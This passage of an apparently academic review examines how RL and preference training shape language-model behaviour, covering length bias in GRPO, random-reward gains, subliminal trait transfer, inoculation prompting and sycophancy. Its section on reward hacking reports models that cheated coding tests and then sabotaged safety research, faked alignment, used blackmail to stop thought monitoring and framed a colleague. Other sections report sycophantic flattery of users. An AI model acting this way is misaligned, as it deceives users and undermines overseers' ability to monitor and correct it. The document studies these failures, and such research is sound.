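DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, wrote longer answers as training went on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to the training formula, though many people had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

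GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response, which the ordinary policy gradient does not do. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.5, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 2,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.0025, and each token of the long one gets only −0.00025. Training therefore discourages the long answer less per token, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

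Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide each answer's loss by its length. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

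Reflection is also a doubtful explanation because DeepSeek's base model wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. In addition, R1-Zero's answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Other studies support the mechanism but disagree about its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained only on correct ones, as we would expect if the wrong answers cause the extra length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets make responses longer because they lead to more wrong answers. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within each GRPO step, so the bias has little effect in GRPO and a larger one in a related algorithm, GSPO.

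Because GRPO divides by length, its updates don't exactly follow the slope of expected reward, which weakens the claim that training favours whatever raises expected reward. Selectionists can still explain the case by taking the objective to be the formula the algorithm actually uses. That formula is easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's original definition does not.

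This case does not support an efficiency explanation based on computation, because long wrong answers take more computation and receive no reward. The reinforcement explanation fits best because it deals with individual updates, where the division is visible. Even so, it is misleading to call a long wrong answer "reinforced", since training only discouraged it less than a short one.

### Gains from random rewards

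A model can improve even when its rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and rewarded its answers at random, with even odds. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched selected wrong labels raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse under the uninformative rewards.

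Much of the gain came from a habit that the Qwen model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right about 61 per cent of the time when it used code and 28 per cent when it did not. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

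It is less clear why random rewards should favour any habit, since each answer's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative and the updates should average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can rise between rounds of sampling, typically to 1.2 times its earlier value. Under that limit, a token's probability can rise from 50 per cent to 60 per cent, but only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. When they turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably, improving in some runs and declining in others.

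Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, which they calculate is too few to explain the gains, and accuracy often rose without clipping. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They suggest that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck.

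Some of the gain on MATH-500 may not be an improvement in reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they got steady gains only from correct rewards. They also attribute much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 to the model adapting to the prompt format. Before any reinforcement learning, the same Qwen model scored 50.6 per cent with its usual format and 69.0 per cent with none in Liu and colleagues' tests. After training with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment, it scored 70.8 per cent.

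Memorised test problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on synthetic problems. They took two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from early in a second stage of training on more selective data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. The figures below are percentages of correct answers and changes in percentage points.

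| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average change | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

This experiment is one of very few on language models that hold both the rewards and the rollouts fixed. Only the starting network differed, so it must explain why the later version gained more. The result is also evidence that Chen and colleagues' account is incomplete, since the same wrong answers got the same lucky rewards in both versions.

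Individual runs varied widely around these averages. This variation resembles genetic drift, in which a gene that makes no difference to survival spreads by chance. A model that starts at 13.5 per cent can rise much further than it can fall, so even undirected changes might raise the average. But the earlier version had slightly more room to rise and less to fall, and it gained less.

Random rewards are the hardest case here for the selection explanation. Every possible policy has the same expected reward, so no behaviour can spread because it gets more reward. If clipping favours common habits, selectionists can say that being common gives a habit fitness, but "fitness" then has nothing to do with reward. Reinforcement can explain a single run by listing the answers that happened to be rewarded, but it can't explain why one model gains more than another from the same list.

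The result is consistent with an explanation based on inductive bias and what the network has already learned, but that explanation does not yet account for it. Mao and colleagues say that the later version has greater "reachability", which they define as the best expected performance that a given kind of training can achieve from a given starting point. Reachability under random rewards therefore describes the outcome of training with those rewards, so it cannot be the cause of that outcome. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

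### Traits that travel in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that contain nothing but numbers and train a "student" model to imitate them. The student becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

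A little algebra shows why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to those weights is what makes the teacher love cats. Let $J$ contain the slopes of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta\theta = \alpha J^{\mathsf T} J \delta$, and

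$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \alpha \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, whatever the prompts are about. This does not guarantee that the student will love cats, since most of the movement may involve other parts of $\delta$.

In most of these experiments, the teacher gets its preference from a prompt rather than a change in its weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work showing that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. It also describes evidence that the preference passes to the student through a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removes the effect.

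Some papers, including *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), argue that teacher and student must share their starting weights for a trait to transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer without shared starting weights, though it was much weaker. They trained many students from 160-million-weight versions of Pythia, an open model, and compared them with controls that learned from an unbiased teacher. The last column covers only students that favoured the animal more than every control did.

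| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Tang and colleagues also generated new lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models, so the frequencies alone can carry much of the signal.

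The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with adapters, which change the weights in only a limited number of directions. They trained one Qwen student with a system prompt, a standing instruction, that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. With Qwen's own system prompt, it did so in 0.9 per cent. Transfer was strongest in adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. But adapters are not essential, since Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

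Subliminal learning weakens the reinforcement explanation most, because there is no reward and the student never mentions cats during training. Training strengthened its imitation of certain numbers. Selectionists can say that the student's new weights were selected because they predict the teacher's numbers better, and that the preference for cats came with them.

Efficiency could explain the link, since a student with few adjustable directions may learn the teacher's overall bias more easily than each number's separate frequency. Transfer is weaker in very large adapters, which fits this explanation because they leave room for other solutions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, which suggests that they copy something broader than one preference. The explanation fits Tang and colleagues' fully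 trained model less well, because that model had plenty of room for a separate solution.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

The most worrying case comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tests that a model could pass by cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in situations unlike the training tasks. The models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

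Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. After 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing it nearly every time.

The researchers then put the models in simulated situations with no coding tests. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor its thoughts. In another, an AI trading assistant could frame a human colleague to expand its role. Misconduct rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did. Models trained on a repaired version of the tasks also behaved better.

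The model had no colleague to frame during training, so it cannot have been rewarded for framing one. This weakens a selection explanation that treats each behaviour separately, a habit Gould and Lewontin criticised. Selectionists can reply that training favoured a broader pattern, such as a willingness to break rules, and that cheating was the only part of that pattern that affected the reward.

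The reinforcement explanation can account for the case if the thoughts behind the cheating were general, but a record of the rollouts would not show how general they were. According to the efficiency explanation, a general change was easier to reach than one confined to coding tests. The experiments on narrow and general misalignment support that claim for training on bad advice, but nobody has made the same measurement for these cheating models.

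### Changing only the instruction

MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting, adding an instruction during training that made cheating acceptable. This largely prevented the wider misconduct without stopping the cheating. Jose and Stastny's version included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Their models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. In an earlier public replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method in the models they tested.

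Gradient overlap can explain the result. Without the instruction, a model that cheats goes against what its prompt seems to ask for, so updates may strengthen a general disregard for instructions. With the instruction, a model can cheat because it was told to. The update can then change weights that respond to that instruction, which affect behaviour less when the instruction is absent.

On this account, an instruction should work better if it already brings out the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model, because training then has less left to change. Researchers can check whether it does so before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction on harmless traits. In one test, a model was trained on playful, brief answers with an instruction to be brief. It became almost as playful as it would have without the instruction, but hardly any briefer.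 Across several such tests, an instruction's effect on the untrained model predicted its effect on training. When an instruction brought out a trait too strongly, training with it could reduce the trait.

Inoculation ties a behaviour to a context rather than removing it. Tan and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while instructing them to be malicious. The models behaved well without the instruction, but misbehaved fairly readily when told "You are evil." Even "You write secure code" brought out some of the bad behaviour.

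In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to stop users from triggering the unwanted behaviour by typing the inoculation instruction. They replaced the English instruction with a made-up token that users cannot type. On a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the English instruction or something close to it led to misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time after one standard form of inoculation, and 0.1 per cent of the time after theirs. Their analysis suggests that the new token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. Anthropic used ordinary inoculation prompting when training Claude Opus 4.6.

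Changing the instruction can also increase the unwanted behaviour. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers removed an instruction encouraging cheating from the training prompts, and training GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions then made it cheat more. The honest answers probably taught the model little, because it already answered honestly most of the time. The reasoning about tests was less expected without the instruction, so learning to imitate it changed the model more. One of the researchers read ten passages of this reasoning and thought seven looked innocent.

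Which answers were rewarded cannot alone explain these differences, since changing the instruction changed what the model learned from the same answers, or from the same kind of cheating. Reinforcement explains the differences well if the context of an answer is part of what training strengthens. Selection can explain them too, because under a permissive instruction a model that follows instructions can get as much reward as one that breaks rules.

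### By-products, shared solutions and prediction

Selectionists can reply that the unrewarded behaviours in all these cases are by-products of selection. This is a fair reply, since evolutionary biologists don't give up natural selection just because some genes spread through their links to favoured ones. It also predicts that a by-product should fade if training samples it and it lowers reward. The extra good examples in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments similarly reduced general misalignment. But the reply doesn't predict which by-products will appear. It would have fitted equally well if cheating on tests had made models more polite. It is also hard to apply to random rewards, where there may be no favoured behaviour for a by-product to accompany.

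Defenders of the efficiency explanation reply that training found the easiest solution to the rewarded task, and that this solution happened to cover other situations. Their explanation also predicts that a behaviour will spread when one change to the network is easier to make than several separate ones. But it is hard to know beforehand which changes are easy. Tang and colleagues tried to measure this by how readily a vector taken from the teacher model could give the student model the same preference. This measure correlated strongly with how much of the preference the student later learned, but the correlation was no longer detectable once they allowed for the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is simpler to measure.

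A model's stated views are no better as a guide. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then expressed this view, even when the researchers argued against it. Yet after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents had misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on them. The documents should have prevented the wider misconduct if it came from a belief that cheating is wrong. Documents that linked cheating to ethical views the model had not previously associated with it did lead to those views after training. Jose and Stastny conclude that creating a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

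The successful predictions came from more specific knowledge. Researchers can work out from GRPO's formula which wrong answers it penalises least, and Wichers and colleagues could estimate an instruction's effect by trying it on the untrained model. A more general test would measure the gradient overlap between a rewarded behaviour and many unrewarded ones, forecast which unrewarded ones would become more common, and then train the model to check. None of these studies appears to have done that. Researchers would need to update the forecast regularly during training, because the gradients change as the weights do.

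## Why models become sycophantic

Sycophancy is a good case for testing the three explanations because researchers have studied the raters, the reward models and the chatbots at each stage of training. The usual explanation is selection. Raters like agreement, so training on their preferences favours models that agree. Measurements from 2026 support part of this, but they also show a lot of sycophancy before preference training starts. In one case, preference training increased sycophancy even though the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

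### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). The assistants gave a poem or an argument warmer feedback when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user challenged its answers. If a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

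All five models had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked at what raters reward. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had already compared, and had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They used these differences to fit a statistical model that predicted which response the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

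The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. The researchers gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. It scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The answers that agreed with the user were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

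Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. During reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated wrong attributions more often. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it. Preference training can therefore be partly responsible for sycophancy that began earlier.

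### Sycophancy before preference training

Researchers have disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. According to Yao and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models tend to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models; only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

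Yang and colleagues measured the percentage of sycophantic responses at successive stages of training, using tests for three kinds of sycophancy. In the pushback test, a user disputes a correct answer to a maths or medical question with increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the opinion test, the user states a view and asks for the model's own, so agreeing half the time would be neutral. In the advice test, another model judges whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

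| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
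| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, came in a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, so raters' preferences are not the obvious cause.

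To find where the sycophancy came from, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity that made the model more sycophantic when they strengthened it. They then measured how strongly the training examples activated that direction. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also fine-tuning datasets. This is only a correlation, and larger chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Raters may therefore have indirectly caused habits that the smaller models learned by imitation.

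How often a model changes its answer is a poor measure of how much the user influenced it. Yao and colleagues separate the model's initial lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the user's, from the push, which is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. Suppose a claim reduces the lead by 3 in both a base model and the chatbot made from it. If the lead was 2 in the base model and 6 in the chatbot, only the base model changes its answer, even though the claim moved both models equally.

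Later training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large. After accounting for this, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different histories. The first is deference to a claim that comes with the question. Every base model already moved towards such claims, and a professor's claim moved it further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets for five pairs of base and released models. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same claim had the stronger effect on both models in the pair.

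The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model given further training gave up its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage of training.

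Base models did give in to pushback in Yang and colleagues' test, possibly because the rebuttals included justifications and citations, whereas the objection in Yao and colleagues' test included no reason.

The results in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with this. The researchers added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer or wrongly labelled examples. Four of the five base models switched from the right answer to the suggested one less than 5 per cent as many times as the chatbots made from them. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't adjust for a base model having fewer chances to switch if it often gets the question wrong without the cue.

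The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, switched more often than its chatbot. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chatbots to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so a recent base model may already have learned from chatbots. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the difference.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a similar separation in 56 models with between 0.3 and 32 billion weights. Instruction tuning mainly increased the model's lead for the true answer. It usually made large models more robust to pressure but could make small ones less robust. A comparison between one base model and its chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what later training does in general.

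### How a preference for agreement changes the model

The theory of Shapira and colleagues starts from the model as it stands before preference training, and asks how optimising a given reward changes its rate of agreement. This starting policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't a base model in the sense used above. Training looks for the policy that maximises

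$$\operatorname{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward. A larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation, because it reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and divided by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy, so that the probabilities add up to one.

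Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The new rate of agreement is the average of $A e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of $A$, gives

$$\text{change in agreement}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

This has the same form as the first term of the Price equation, with $e^{\beta r}/Z$ as relative fitness. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting responses.

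Suppose every agreeing response gets 0.5 more reward than every correction, and $\beta=1$. If the model agrees 30 per cent of the time before training, it will agree about 41 per cent of the time afterwards. If it starts at 1 per cent, it will reach only about 1.6 per cent. The odds of agreeing rise by the same factor in both cases, $e^{0.5}$ or about 1.65, so the final rate still depends heavily on how often the model agreed after earlier training.

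With weak optimisation, the change in the rate of agreement is roughly $\beta$ times the covariance of agreement with the reward itself, so agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose corrections earn 0, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn −0.5 and the tenth, a persuasive one, earns 3. Agreeing responses earn less on average, so at $\beta=0.1$ an agreement rate that starts at 30 per cent falls slightly. At $\beta=1$ it rises to about 52 per cent, because training makes the persuasive responses much more likely.

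The reward gap comes from raters' choices between agreeing and correcting responses. If the Bradley–Terry model describes those choices, a reward advantage of 0.5 for agreement means that raters prefer the agreeing response about 62 per cent of the time. The gap depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing response winning, rather than how many comparisons it wins, so a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

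Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters in Sharma and colleagues' study judged misconceptions attributed to someone else, so the study would have missed some of this effect.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

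They then had an instruction-tuned model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest score. As the number of attempts grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The language model's weights never changed, so this isolates the effect of the reward better than comparing finished chatbots does.

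The result also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The overall effect of training on such a reward depends on how large the reward gaps are, how often the model already agrees and which prompts the training includes. This may help explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons.

The theorem describes an ideal that real training only approximates. It assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, and the account of rater bias assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. The theory also assumes that what a model learns on one prompt has no effect on any other, but in a real network prompts share weights.

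### Preference data that do not favour agreement

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Averaged over 11 different objections, the rate was 12 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent after DPO, a method that trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

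For half of the DPO pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected response, without judging the responses individually. The large model was better, but it also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

An AI judge found that 5.9 per cent of the preferred responses in the full dataset agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4 per cent of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one only 10.6 per cent of the time. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples, and the model did not wrongly give in to any of those corrections.

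Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels. Training produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent when the large model's responses were preferred and 0.6 per cent when the small model's were. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from which response training favoured. They also trained 15 models on pairs written by other combinations of teachers. The ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

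The researchers could not trace the increase in sycophancy to particular examples. Removing the 60,000 preference pairs that an attribution method identified as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, and about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full increase. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of it, so the contrast with the rejected responses matters.

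This resembles subliminal learning, because the model picked up a habit that the data never showed. In Sober's terms, DPO selected *for* the large model's way of responding, and there was only selection *of* giving in to objections. Shapira and colleagues' account of where the reward gap comes from doesn't cover this case. In their idealised setting, only comparisons between agreeing and correcting responses can make the reward favour agreement on a prompt. In OLMo 3, the comparisons involving false beliefs mostly favoured correction, but the model still learned to give in elsewhere.

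The covariance theorem can still hold here, because DPO implicitly gives every response a reward, including responses to prompts outside the training data. That reward may favour giving in to an objection even though this was not the preferred response in any training pair, but then rater bias would not explain the sycophancy.

The result does not apply to all preference training. Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly during DPO, for which its developers drew pairs from a wide range of models and had another model judge them. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs written by the large and small Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. Both versions used DPO, so comparing only the algorithms would miss the difference.

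### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

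GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

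A model could become sycophantic without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose its reward is a weighted sum of two signals, where the main signal favours corrections by 0.4 and user feedback favours agreement by 1. The total favours agreement once user feedback carries more than two sevenths of the weight. Several small changes could together push the balance past that point, even if each looked harmless when tested alone.

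The thumbs signal also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who believes a false claim and asks about it will have trouble noticing that the answer is wrong. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the signal caused.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

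Reinforcement and selection explain different parts of this episode. The candidate model became more sycophantic during training because updates made highly rated responses more likely, and agreeable responses were probably among them. The later decision to release the model did not change its weights, but it meant that people used the sycophantic version until it was rolled back.

OpenAI's choices also shaped the training, because the company tests adjustments to its training separately and combines the promising ones. User approval influenced both the reward and the trial meant to check the result. If users enjoy flattery, both will favour it, so the trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy.

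Even if agreement is easy for neural networks in general, that can't explain the episode by itself, since the earlier and later versions were both GPT-4o. It might explain why agreement increased so readily once the rewards changed, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence about that.

### Whether agreeing is cheaper than checking

Repeating a user's answer seems to need less computation than working out the right one. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, mentioning an option before the question, without endorsing it, made the model more likely to choose it. This had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Part of what looks like deference may therefore come from a simple mechanism that raises the probability of any letter that has just appeared. Such a mechanism would help predict text, because words often recur, and base models have it before any rater is involved.

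When a user objects with only "I don't think that's right", there is no new answer to copy, and repeating the old one takes the least computation. Base models mostly repeat it, but chatbots more often abandon it and have to find another. Saving computation is therefore a poor explanation of why later training made chatbots give in.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) varied how easily models could check a claim while keeping the type of task the same, and found that models give in less when they can verify the claim themselves. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that writing out reasoning before answering reduces sycophancy, but can also mask what remains. Both results suggest that models sometimes agree because checking is difficult at the moment they answer.

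Reasoning doesn't always prevent sycophancy, though. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained detectors to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would end up agreeing with the user. The detectors were right 55 to 68 per cent of the time just before the model began reasoning, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 73 to 78 per cent of the time by the sentence where the model committed to an answer. The tendency to agree grew during the reasoning, so these models' sycophancy was not just a way of skipping it.

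These experiments changed how much work checking took after training, when the model already had the habit of agreeing, so none of them shows that training installed agreement because it took less work. A proper test would train two copies of the same starting model on different sets of questions. Users would be wrong equally often in both sets, and the rewards for agreeing and for correcting would be the same in both, but the users' claims would be easier to check in one. If efficiency matters, the model trained on the easy claims should learn to check them, while the other should learn to agree.

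Indirect evidence suggests that agreement is easy to learn. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that an internal direction for sycophancy forms within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining, and that strengthening it still changes the finished chatbot's behaviour. Later training may only need to strengthen something already in the network, as in emergent misalignment. But a network has directions for many traits, including some that training doesn't bring out, so this doesn't explain why training brings out sycophancy in particular.

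### Different kinds of sycophancy, different causes

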